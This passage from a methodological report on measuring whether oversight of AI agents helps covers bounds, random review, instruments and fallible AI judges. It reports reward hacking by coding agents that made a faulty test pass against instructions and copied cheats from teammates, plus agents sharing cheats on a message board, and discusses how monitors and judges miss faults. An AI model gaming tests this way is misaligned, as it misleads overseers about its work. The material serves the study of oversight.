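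The rescued and spoiled answers in this study can be counted because the researchers knew whether the model's recorded answer to each question was right. Participants gave 768 final answers. On the 192 questions where the model had been wrong, they were right 72 times. Given their overall score of 71%, they were wrong roughly 100 times where the model had been right. Compared with accepting the model's answers, the conversations rescued about 9% of answers and spoiled about 13%, a loss of 4 points. The monotone response assumption is therefore false for that comparator. Compared with people working alone, the same conversations produced a gain of 16 points.

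Not all of the 72 rescues came from good judgment. In 20 of those conversations, the model supported the right answer this time and never clearly contradicted it. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or did both.

Reading both arguments did not clearly help overall. In the preregistered test, the groups did not differ significantly in how much their accuracy improved (p = 0.43). In an exploratory analysis, the group with the arguments was more accurate on questions where the model was wrong (p < 0.001), which is where oversight matters most. However, the probabilities this group gave for its answers were worse overall, with a Brier score (an average squared error, so lower is better) of 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the other group. Recchia and colleagues explain that participants without the arguments trusted the model more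 confidently, and the model was usually right.

The second study gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. For each question, everyone saw a written answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also saw a list of points to check, written by the same model. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.19). Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggested checks likely to be productive, so this is a weak test of what good guidance could do.

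Among the first 67 participants, the list appeared to lower scores (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). The difference disappeared among the other 39, who earned $15 for each correct answer and could stop their research early. Participants in both groups became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Ten other people used web search without AI help and also scored 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 people in the main study, but ten people are too few to show much.

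An earlier experiment, run in 2022 by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, had a more encouraging result: people who talked to a model did better than both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, answers tended to be worse after longer conversations. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. A repeat of the experiment showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted what the model told them, a strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

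The reanalysis is suggestive at best, since nobody assigned conversation lengths. People probably asked more about the questions they found hardest, and they would have got more of those wrong anyway. This is the same selection problem as in the running example. The pattern was also absent from the reading-comprehension questions in the same experiment, so the proposed strategy cannot explain why people beat the model there.

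Researchers knew before these studies that combining people with AI can worsen performance. Recchia and colleagues summarise a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to fall short of that standard when the AI was better than the person, and to exceed it when the person was better than the AI. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no average loss, and all 106 predate current models.

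### Harm from an accurate monitor

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) show in *The Intervention Paradox* that an overseer can be good at spotting failures and still do harm. They trained a small AI critic to predict, during a task, whether an agent would fail. Given one sample from a run that failed and one from a run that succeeded, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

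Vasudev and colleagues ran agents on the same tasks with and without the critic. On multi-step research questions, an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time without the critic and 35% to 39% of the time with it, depending on the settings. An agent built on GLM-4.7 lost between zero and about 4 percentage points with the critic. The critic helped slightly on simulated household tasks, where agents nearly always failed. In the best statistically significant result there, one agent's success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%.

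A simple formula explains how the same critic can help in one place and do damage in another. Let f be the share of tasks that fail without the critic, r the share of those failures that it rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. Then

benefit = f × r − (1 − f) × d

The benefit is positive only when f is greater than d / (r + d). In a 50-task pilot of the household tasks, about 89% of runs failed without the critic (f). The critic rescued about 12% of the failures (r) and spoiled about 56% of the successes (d). The threshold is 56 / (12 + 56), or about 82%, so the formula predicts a gain of 4 to 5 points. With the same two rates, an agent that failed only half the time would lose about 22 points.

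The spoiled share probably overstates the damage. Agents behave partly at random, so even without a critic, some successes would become failures on a second run and some failures would become successes. The average losses are better evidence of harm than counts of individual runs. For MiniMax-M2.1, they are also too large to be explained by a few unlucky runs.

Most of the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was often already on course for a correct answer. Vasudev and colleagues also calculated the gain if the system interrupted only the runs that were going to fail. Monotone response would then hold by construction, because no interruption could turn a success into a failure. Even then, the gain on the research questions was only 4 to 8 points. These figures come from one small critic and two crude kinds of interruption, and a more capable critic that explained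 the agent's mistake might do better.

### A weaker version of "never hurts"

The company can keep its range of 0 to 44 points even if review spoils some tasks. It only has to assume that review would not lower the average outcome among the 4,000 reviewed tasks or among the 6,000 unreviewed ones. In each group, the tasks that review rescues must at least make up for those it spoils.

Chen and colleagues use an assumption of this kind to study Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. They assume a direction for the average effect within certain groups, but allow the programme to harm some individuals. Under this and their other assumptions, they find that Job Corps raised employment among participants by 4.9 to 9.3 percentage points. They also estimate bounds without assuming this direction, to check whether the assumption is plausible.

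The weaker version is more believable for human review, where an occasional bad correction is almost certain. It is still an assumption about the average, so results like those for MiniMax-M2.1 refute it too. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic before deploying it. A company that can run such a pilot has little reason to assume "never hurts" without testing it.

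### When oversight leaves tasks unfinished

Some methods prevent faults by stopping tasks. For example, a reviewer may refuse to approve an action, and the agent may give up, leaving the company with no finished work to score. Suppose a trial uses coin flips to decide which of 2,000 tasks run with such a method.

| Result (invented trial) | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Completed correctly | 792 | 684 |
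| Completed with an error | 108 | 36 |
| Unfinished | 100 | 280 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Without the method, 90% of tasks are completed, and 88% of those are correct. With it, 72% are completed, and 95% of those are correct. The share of completed tasks that are correct is 7 points higher with the method, but the two sets of completed tasks may differ, even though random assignment made the two groups alike at the start. The method may have improved the agent's work, or it may only have stopped the hardest tasks.

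A technique from Lee (2008), *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, can bound the effect of oversight on tasks that would be completed with or without it. Lee was studying whether the Job Corps training programme raised wages. Researchers can observe wages only for people who have jobs, and the programme also changed who had a job.

Lee's method requires an assumption about direction. Here, it is that the oversight method only reduces completion, so an agent would also complete without oversight any task it completes with it. Under this assumption, the 720 tasks completed with oversight would all have been completed either way, and 95% of them are correct. Because the two groups were alike at the start, about 720 of the 900 tasks completed without oversight would also have been completed with it. The oversight method would have stopped the other 180 or so.

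Nobody knows which 180 they are, but the company can work out the two extremes:

- If the method would have stopped all 108 tasks with errors and 72 correct ones, the remaining 720 are all correct. The effect is 95 − 100 = −5 points.
- If it would have stopped 180 correct tasks, 612 of the remaining 720 are correct, which is 85%. The effect is 95 − 85 = +10 points.

The effect on tasks completed either way is therefore between −5 and +10 points. This range includes both the raw gap of +7 and zero. Trimming removes the best or worst results from the group with more completed tasks. The share to remove is the difference in completion rates divided by the higher rate, which in this trial is (90 − 72) / 90, or 20%.

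The width of the range depends on how much the method changes completion, and it can be small even when many outcomes are missing. In the Job Corps data, wages were missing for about 54% of people 90 weeks after random assignment, but Lee still estimated that the programme raised wages by between 4.2% and 4.3%. The range was narrow because the programme had hardly changed the share of people with jobs at that point. At the end of four years, the worst-case bounds were about −75% and +80%, while Lee's method gave a range of −3.7% to 11.2%, even after allowing for sampling error.

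The assumption fails if a method stops some tasks and helps to finish others. A reviewer might block a risky payment but also supply a missing password that lets a stalled task continue. Lee notes that data on outcomes, treatment and completion alone are not enough to test the assumption. A limited check is possible when completion rates are equal in the two groups. The completed tasks in each group should then have similar characteristics, such as length and type, and a clear difference would suggest that the method stops some kinds of task and helps to finish others.

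The company can drop the assumption about direction if the two completion rates add up to more than 100%, as Lee explains using work by Junni Zhang and Donald Rubin. In the invented trial they add up to 162%. Without the method, 90% of tasks are completed. At most 28% of all tasks go unfinished with it, so at least 90 − 28 = 62% would be completed either way. Trimming both groups to that size gives a range of about −6 to +17 points. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) keeps an assumption about direction but lets the direction differ between kinds of task. The company might assume that the method only reduces completion of payment tasks and only increases completion of research tasks. Its records would then need to show the kind of each task.

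None of these ranges accounts for the loss from tasks that the method stopped. Comparing all the tasks in each group requires no assumption about completion, and it shows that the share completed correctly fell from 79.2% to 68.4%, while the share completed with an error fell from 10.8% to 3.6%. A company whose agents draft internal notes would probably reject a method that loses 108 correct notes to avoid 72 bad ones, but a company whose agents send payments might accept the same tradeoff.

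## Random assignment and instruments

The assumptions so far concern how staff choose tasks for review or how review affects those tasks. A company that runs its own review process can instead choose the tasks at random.

### Why a draw removes selection

Suppose a computer flips a virtual coin for each of 10,000 tasks to decide whether staff review it. The coin flip can't depend on anything about the task, including things nobody recorded. Apart from chance, tasks in the two groups would therefore end well equally often if none were reviewed, and equally often if all were. The head start is zero, and each group provides the rate that was missing for the other. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014) shows that the upper and lower bounds then both equal the raw gap, so the company gets a single number with a margin of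 error.

A random draw also helps when some outcomes are unchecked. In the earlier invented example, a monitor read 80% of sessions, and the overall fault rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%. If people check a random 1,000 of the unread sessions and find faults in 2% of them, the estimate for all sessions is 0.8% + (20% × 2%) = 1.2%, and the only remaining uncertainty is sampling error. The company can audit a judge's labels in the same way (see "Outcomes scored by fallible judges").

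### When some tasks ignore the draw

People often don't follow their random assignment. Chen and colleagues report that in the Job Corps trial, only about 73% of the young people offered a place enrolled, and 4.3% of the control group also enrolled, some through staff errors and others after a three-year ban on their enrolment ended.

In another hypothetical trial, a random draw selects 5,000 of 10,000 tasks for review, but staff don't always follow it. They review some unselected tasks that look dangerous and leave some selected tasks that look routine unreviewed.

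| Group (invented trial) | Share of tasks | End well with review | End well without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed only if drawn | 70% | 96% | 90% |
| Always reviewed | 10% | 90% | Unknown |
| Never reviewed | 20% | Unknown | 95% |

The company's records don't show which group a task belongs to. They show only this:

| Record (invented trial) | Drawn | Not drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, ended well | 3,810 | 450 |
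| Reviewed, serious fault | 190 | 50 |
| Not reviewed, ended well | 950 | 4,100 |
| Not reviewed, serious fault | 50 | 400 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The drawn tasks ended well in 4,760 cases (95.2%), compared with 4,550 (91.0%) for the others. The effect of the draw is therefore 4.2 percentage points. This is the benefit of the company's actual policy, including overrides, compared with not drawing any tasks.

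The draw makes no difference to tasks that staff always review or never review, so all 4.2 points come from the other 70%. The average effect of review in that group is 4.2 / 70% = 6 points. Economists call this the local average treatment effect, a term from Imbens and Angrist (1994).

The company can check the 6 points by subtraction. Staff reviewed 500 tasks that weren't drawn, so these belong to the "always" group, and about 500 more like them must be among the drawn tasks. Removing those from the 4,000 drawn tasks that staff reviewed leaves 3,500, of which 3,360 (3,810 − 450) ended well, or 96%. The same subtraction for unreviewed tasks gives (4,100 − 950) / 3,500 = 90%.

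The overrides bring selection back, so it would be a mistake to ignore the draw and compare all reviewed tasks with all unreviewed ones. Selection reduces that gap to about 2.8 points, less than half the effect in the first group.

The 6 points may not be the figure the company needs. Richardson and colleagues describe two complaints about such effects in medicine: the people who follow their assignment in a trial may differ from those who would take the drug after approval, and nobody can generally tell in advance who belongs to the first group. Similarly, the company can't pick out the 70% of tasks before the draw, and a decision to review everything would affect the other 30% too.

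### What makes a valid instrument

An instrument is something that changes which tasks staff review but does not affect outcomes in any other way. The draw in the trial is an instrument if it meets three conditions.

The instrument must be random, or as good as random. A company without a random draw might use reviewers' working hours instead, since tasks that arrive at night get no review. But night-time tasks may come from customers in other countries, with different requests and a different fault rate.

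The draw must also be relevant, meaning it changes which tasks get reviewed. If reviewers ignored the draw and picked their usual 40% of tasks in both groups, tasks in the two groups would end well equally often, no matter how much review helped.

Finally, the draw must affect the outcome only through review, a condition economists call the exclusion restriction. Suppose the system marks drawn tasks "selected for review" where the agent can read it. The agent may then work more carefully on those tasks, even the ones that staff never review. The 4.2 points would then combine the effect of review with the effect of the label. The company can prevent this by making the draw after the agent has finished its work.

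The 6-point figure also requires that staff never review a task only because it was *not* drawn. This condition would fail if a supervisor checked the risky tasks that were not drawn but left the risky tasks that were drawn to reviewers who then ran out of time.

### The range for all tasks

Two rates in the trial remain unknown: how often the "always" group would end well without review, and how often the "never" group would end well with it. Calling these u and v, the benefit over all tasks is

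(70% × 6) + 10% × (90 − u) + 20% × (v − 95)

Setting u to 100 and v to 0 gives the lowest value, 4.2 − 1 − 19 = −15.8 points. Setting u to 0 and v to 100 gives the highest, 4.2 + 9 + 1 = +14.2 points. The range is 30 points wide because 30% of tasks are handled the same way whatever the draw, and each of those tasks has one score that the trial can never measure.

Most of the possible harm comes from the "never" group. If staff let the draw decide for those tasks too, the range would narrow from 30 points to 10. This would probably be a better use of effort than running a larger trial with the same overrides, which would not narrow the range.

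Such a range can still show the direction of the effect when the effect is large. Richardson and colleagues describe a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 337 people. Of those assigned the drug, 38.8% didn't take it, while nobody in the placebo group took it. If everyone took the drug, the chance of a large fall in cholesterol would rise by between 39.2 and 78.0 percentage points. The width of this range is again the share of people who ignored their assignment, but here even the lower bound is a substantial benefit. These figures don't account for sampling error.

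If the company also assumes that review never hurts, the unknown effects in both groups are at least zero. The range becomes 4.2 to 14.2 points, and its lower bound is the effect of the draw.

Chen and colleagues instead assume a ranking of the groups. For the company, this would mean that the "always" tasks are the riskiest and the "never" tasks the safest. Without review, the "always" tasks would end well at most 90% of the time, like the first group. With review, the "never" tasks would end well at least 96% of the time. The lower bound rises to 4.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 4.4 points, even if review sometimes does harm.

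The trial offers some evidence for this ranking. With review, the "always" group did worse than the first group (90% against 96%), and without review the "never" group did better than the first group (95% against 90%). Each comparison tests the assumption under only one condition, because nobody has observed the "always" group without review or the "never" group with it. Chen and colleagues used such a ranking to study people who would never enrol in Job Corps, more than a quarter of the total. Their preferred bounds suggest that the programme would have raised employment in this group by at least 2.5 points, although other bounds did not exclude zero effect.

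### Balke and Pearl's linear programme

Working out bounds by hand gets harder as assumptions change. In *Counterfactual Probabilities*, Balke and Pearl (1994) treat the problem as a linear programme, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under constraints that are also sums.

Tasks fall into four groups by how the draw affects review: staff review them always, never, only if drawn, or only if not drawn. They also fall into four groups by how review affects the outcome: they end well either way, fail either way, end well only if reviewed (rescued), or fail only if reviewed (spoiled). Together these make 16 types of task. Their shares are unknown, but they can't be negative and must add up to 100%. Each figure in the company's records is the sum of the shares of certain types. For example, drawn tasks that went unreviewed and failed must belong to one of four types. The benefit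 is the total share of rescued types minus the total share of spoiled types. A computer can then find the lowest and highest benefit among all the mixtures of types that fit the records.

Balke and Pearl also solved the problem in general, which gives several candidate formulas for each bound. The highest of the lower candidates and the lowest of the upper candidates are the sharp bounds. For the invented trial, they are

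lowest = (reviewed and ended well, if drawn) + (not reviewed and failed, if not drawn) − 100 = 76.2 + 8 − 100 = −15.8

highest = 100 − (reviewed and failed, if drawn) − (not reviewed and ended well, if not drawn) = 100 − 3.8 − 82 = +14.2

These match the earlier range, although Balke and Pearl allow for tasks that get a review only if they are *not* drawn. The company can therefore report the range for all tasks without assuming that no such tasks exist, but it still needs that assumption for the 6-point figure.

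The linear programme can give narrower bounds than simpler methods when some people do the opposite of what the instrument encourages. Balke and Pearl invent a case in which a company mails free samples of an antacid to a random 10% of households. Half of the people who take the antacid develop ulcers, compared with 26% of those who don't, so the drug looks harmful. Bounding the ulcer rates with and without the drug separately, then subtracting, gives an effect between −36 and +1 percentage points. The linear programme narrows this to between −23 and −15, so the drug must prevent ulcers on average. The raw comparison is misleading because people with early symptoms are more likely to take the drug.

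### Monotone instruments

Valid instruments are hard to find outside a trial. Manski and Pepper propose a weaker version, the monotone instrument. An ordinary instrument divides tasks into groups that would have the same average outcome under the same treatment. With a monotone instrument, one group's average only has to be at least as high as the other's.

The complexity of a task could serve as a monotone instrument. Suppose half the tasks in the running example are simple and half complex, and staff review 20% of the simple ones and 60% of the complex ones. In both halves, 95% of reviewed and 90% of unreviewed tasks end well. If staff reviewed everything, the worst-case range for good outcomes would be 19% to 99% for simple tasks and 57% to 97% for complex ones. But if simple tasks would end well at least as often as complex ones, their lower bound must also be 57%. This raises the lower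 bound for all tasks from 38% to 57%. By the same reasoning, the upper bound without review falls from 94% to 92%. The range for the benefit is then −35 to +44 points, instead of −56 to +44.

That is an improvement, but not enough to show whether review helps. Manski and Pepper found something similar in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, where they used test scores as a monotone instrument. The scores alone did little to narrow the range for the effect of schooling on wages, but they gave fairly tight bounds when combined with monotone response and monotone selection.

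### Computing bounds automatically

The algorithm autobounds, from Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues, extends Balke and Pearl's approach to many other problems, including missing data and measurement error. The user supplies the quantity of interest, a diagram of what affects what, any further assumptions, and the data. The software lists every type of unit that the diagram allows and turns the assumptions and data into constraints on the share of each type. It then searches for the lowest and highest values of the quantity consistent with these constraints.

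*Learning From Imperfect Research Designs* (Cooper, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) uses autobounds to reanalyse a study of whether voting is a habit. Before Michigan's August 2006 primary, researchers sent randomly chosen voters a mailing saying that their neighbours would learn whether they had voted. Alexander Coppock and Donald Green later used the mailing as an instrument to estimate whether voting in the primary made people more likely to vote in November.

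The mailing got about 8.3% of people to vote in the primary who otherwise wouldn't have. Voting in the primary raised these people's chance of voting in November by about 13 percentage points, if the mailing affected November turnout only by getting people to vote in the primary. But some people may still have remembered the mailing in November. Cooper and colleagues recomputed the bounds, allowing the mailing to directly affect whether a small share of voters turned out in November. Once that share was slightly more than 1%, the data no longer showed whether voting in the primary made people more or less likely to vote again.

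The result is fragile because the mailing raised November turnout by only about 1.1 points, and a direct effect on about 1% of voters could account for nearly all of that increase. In the invented trial of review, the draw has a total effect of 4.2 points, so the label "selected for review" would have to change the outcomes of about 4.2% of tasks to account for all of it.

For all voters, the range was −52.0 to +39.7 points, even assuming the mailing had no direct effect. The range is 91.7 points wide because that is the share of people whose decision to vote in the primary did not depend on the mailing. A company whose reviewers mostly ignored the random assignment would also get a wide range.

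Autobounds can also detect when the data contradict the assumptions. Suppose 82% of undrawn tasks went unreviewed and ended well, while 25% of drawn tasks went unreviewed and failed. With a valid instrument, at least 82% of all tasks would end well without review and at least 25% would fail without it, which is impossible because the two shares add up to 107%. Cooper and colleagues found a contradiction of this kind in one analysis from a study of bombing in the Vietnam War, which had used earlier insurgent control of a village as an instrument. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because many invalid instruments also pass.

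### When reviewing one task affects another

The worst-case bounds and everything so far in this section assume that reviewing one task doesn't change the result of another. When it does, statisticians call this interference, and random assignment doesn't remove it.

Suppose, in another invented example, that 86% of tasks end well when nobody reviews anything. The company then reviews a random half and adds every correction to notes that all its agents read. After that, 94% of reviewed tasks end well, and 90% of unreviewed ones. The gap between the two groups is 4 points, but review raised the overall rate by 6 points, from 86% to 92%. The gap could also overstate the benefit, for example if reviewing some tasks delayed the others.

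The company can avoid this problem by assigning review to whole teams of agents, where the teams share no notes, messages or code with each other. The unit is then the team, so 20 teams with 500 tasks each provide 20 independent units instead of 10,000.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how large these effects can be. In 17 preregistered experiments, 20,111 agents built on six frontier models worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

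Agents built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, with a shared record that showed teammates' code from the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In those teams, the cheats came from live teammates, so Vaid did not control which agents saw one. Later experiments controlled this by planting cheats in the record. Going from no accepted cheats to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1. The 44% is high partly because these agents had been told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading the same statement, without seeing any cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never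 cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting cheats did not always stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The reviewer would score almost perfectly on catching cheats, but that score doesn't measure what other agents learn from the rejected code. The reviewer may still have been useful, since agents copied accepted cheats much more often. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

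Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record didn't show whether any code had been accepted. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of spread than the planted records, because nobody assigned cheating neighbours other than the planted agent. If some problems were easier to cheat on, agents working on them would cheat more and have more cheating neighbours.

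Vaid also tested a simple form of oversight by having planted honest agents post warnings about the faulty test in some networks. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in those networks, compared with 30% where the honest agents stayed silent. This comparison accounts for the spread of cheating between agents because Vaid varied the warnings between whole networks, though 12 networks is a small number. When the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

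All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes cheating that spread through a shared library that automatically stored every accepted proof. Spread is harder to separate from selection in real incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that shared ways to cheat on a message board, and notes that they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

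### When oversight feeds training

Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats cause lasting misbehaviour if they enter a model's training data. Testing this would require randomly assigning whole training runs to use the oversight method or not, then comparing the resulting models. Randomly choosing which tasks the judge scores would reveal little, because when developers train a model on the judge's verdicts, each verdict can change how the model behaves on every later task.

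Suppose a developer trains one model with oversight and one without, then tests both on 100,000 tasks. The first gets 95% right and the second gets 92%. The margin of error from the test tasks is only about 0.2 points, but it applies only to the difference between these two models. Training also involves chance, such as the order of the examples, and two runs with the same method might differ by 3 points.

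To find out, the developer has to repeat the training. In this invented example, four runs without oversight score 90%, 92%, 92% and 94%, and four runs with it score 93%, 95%, 95% and 97%. The average difference is still 3 points, but the 95% interval now runs from about 0.2 to 5.8. More test tasks would hardly narrow the interval, and more training runs may cost too much.

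## Outcomes scored by fallible judges

The previous section assumed that every outcome recorded in the trials was correct. But a person or a program has to decide whether each task ended in a serious fault, and both make mistakes.

Suppose a new hypothetical trial randomly assigns 10,000 tasks to each of two arms, one with oversight and one without. An AI judge reads every finished task and flags those it classifies as faulty. It flags 10% of tasks without oversight and 6% with it. The benefit is the fall in the true fault rate, but the company sees only the 4-percentage-point fall in the flag rate.

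Two properties of the judge connect them. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real faults that it flags, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of sound outputs that it passes. If θ is the true fault rate, the flag rate w is

w = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR)

The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false alarms. A judge with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 97% would flag 10.7% of tasks if 10% were faulty, and 3% if none were. A company that knew both rates exactly could solve for the fault rate:

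θ = (w + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. The hard part is knowing the two rates.

### Why more votes are not enough

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without assumptions about how the models' errors are related, models' votes alone leave the fault rate anywhere from 0% to 100%, for any number of models and any number of repeated questions. A company with no human labels therefore can't bound the fault rate by having several models vote unless it also assumes something about their errors, such as that they cancel out.

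Suppose five models all flag the same 10% of tasks as faulty. Because the flags might have nothing to do with the faults, the fault rate could be anywhere from 0%, if every flag is a false alarm, to 100%, if every task that passed has a missed fault. A sixth model that flags the same tasks would not narrow this range, because it could be making the same mistakes.

Assuming that faulty outputs get at least as many flags, on average, as sound ones doesn't help, because the averages could be equal and the votes could still be unrelated to the truth. A larger sample doesn't help either. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that any method whose 95% intervals are valid without further assumptions must return the whole range from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

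Older methods avoid this result by assuming that judges err independently, so that agreement beyond chance can come only from the truth. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows that three independent judges, each better than chance, are enough to determine a single value without human labels.

Language models are unlikely to meet this condition, since they share training data and often learn from each other's outputs. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how closely errors matched when one model voted repeatedly on deliberately tricky comparisons. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, where 1 means the votes are always right or wrong together. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries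 of different models also did worse than independence would predict. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that an added monitor sharpens an evaluation only if it can distinguish cases that all the existing monitors confuse.

In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, three judges shared some of their errors. The method that assumes the judges err independently estimated a success rate of 50.2%, when the true rate was 52.5%. Allowing for shared errors gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%, which contains the true rate, but the votes alone can't determine how much shared error to allow for.

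### What calibration adds

That outside information usually comes from calibration, in which experts label a sample of outputs and the company compares the judge's verdicts with their labels. Suppose calibration supports assuming that the judge flags at least a share a of real faults and passes at least a share b of sound outputs. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer derive a bound on the fault rate from each of these minimums.

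- The judge flags at least a × θ of all tasks correctly, so w ≥ a × θ. The fault rate is therefore at most w / a.
- The judge flags at most all of the faults and a share 1 − b of the sound outputs, so w ≤ θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b). Rearranging, the fault rate is at least (w + b − 1) / b, or zero if that is negative.

The upper bound assumes that the judge missed as many faults as the limit a allows and raised no false alarms. The lower bound assumes that it caught every fault and raised as many false alarms as the limit b allows. These bounds are sharp for a judge that only flags or passes.

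Chen, Rambachan and Tamer tested the method on 1,000 responses, 65% of which were toxic according to labels settled by experts. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses. It caught 79.5% of the toxic ones and passed 87.1% of the others. If we assume only that these two rates are minimums, the share of toxic responses is between (56.2 + 87.1 − 100) / 0.871 = 49.7% and 56.2 / 0.795 = 70.7%.

Adding two weaker judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, did not narrow the range. If the researchers had stored only the number of votes for each response, adding them would have widened it to 34.8%–73.1%, because a vote from Claude-2, which caught only 34.5% of toxic responses, would have counted as much as a vote from GPT-4. A company that uses several judges should therefore record which judges flagged each response.

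The test was favourable because the minimums came from the same responses as the flag rate. Using a measured rate as a minimum also allows for the judge doing better on new data, but not worse. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer therefore repeated the calculation with cautious lower limits of 75.5% and 82.3%, which allow for sampling error in the calibration. The range widened to 46.8–74.4%. The judge's rates could still fall below these limits if it is later used on different kinds of response.

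### Equal and unequal errors

The company can now calculate a range for the benefit. Suppose its calibration supports a TPR of at least 80% and a TNR of at least 97% in both arms. The true fault rate is then

without oversight: (10 + 97 − 100) / 0.97 = 7.2% to 10 / 0.80 = 12.5%

with oversight: (6 + 97 − 100) / 0.97 = 3.1% to 6 / 0.80 = 7.5%

If the judge's errors can differ between the arms, the smallest possible reduction in faults is 7.2 − 7.5 = −0.3 points and the largest is 12.5 − 3.1 = +9.4 points. The smallest occurs if the judge catches every fault in the arm without oversight but misses a fifth of the faults in the arm with oversight.

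The range is much narrower if the judge has the same TPR and the same TNR in both arms. Subtracting one arm's flag-rate equation from the other's gives

fall in flags = (fall in faults) × (TPR + TNR − 1)

The last factor is between 0.80 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.77 and 1, so the judge's errors can only make the benefit look smaller than it is. The actual reduction in faults is between 4 / 1 = 4.0 points and 4 / 0.77 = 5.2 points.

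*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) makes the same distinction for companies that use AI judges to compare two versions of a product. In an invented example, a judge passes 90% of good outputs and rejects 95% of bad ones. If those rates hold for both versions, the measured difference between them is 15% smaller than the true one but has the same sign. But if the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good outputs, perhaps because of their style, a real improvement from 63% to 65% good outputs appears as a loss of 0.25 percentage points. Testing more outputs would not correct this error and would make the company more confident in the wrong result.

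Schultzberg also covers the case in between, where a company knows the most that the judge's rates could differ between the arms. If that maximum is 1 point for each rate in the oversight trial, the reduction is between 3.0 and 6.4 points.

| Judge's error rates in the two arms (invented trial) | Smallest reduction in faults | Largest reduction in faults |
|---|---|---|
| May differ, within the two minimums | −0.3 | +9.4 |
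| Differ by at most 1 point each | +3.0 | +6.4 |
| Equal | +4.0 | +5.2 |

### How oversight changes the judge's errors

Oversight changes the outputs that the judge sees, so error rates may differ between the two arms even when the same judge scores both.

Reviewers may remove the faults that are easiest to spot. Suppose 1,000 tasks without oversight contain 60 obvious faults and 40 subtle ones, and the judge flags every obvious fault, half the subtle ones and nothing else. Its TPR is 80%. In another 1,000 tasks with the same mix of faults, reviewers fix 50 of the obvious ones, leaving 10 obvious and 40 subtle. The judge flags 30 of the 50 remaining faults, so its TPR is now 60%. The true fault rate fell by 5 points, from 10% to 5%. A company that used the original 80% to correct both arms would calculate a fall of 6.25 points, from 10% to 3.75%.

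*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that AI judges are generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at identifying explicit harms such as violence. If reviewers are also better at catching explicit harms, the faults they miss will be the ones the judge also tends to miss.

Oversight can also make an agent's runs longer, for example when a reviewer sends work back. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three AI judges on a public set of web tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. The analysis doesn't show that length caused the drop, since longer runs may differ in other ways. But if a judge mistakes more successes for failures in the arm with oversight, the benefit will look smaller than it is.

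### One calibration for every agent

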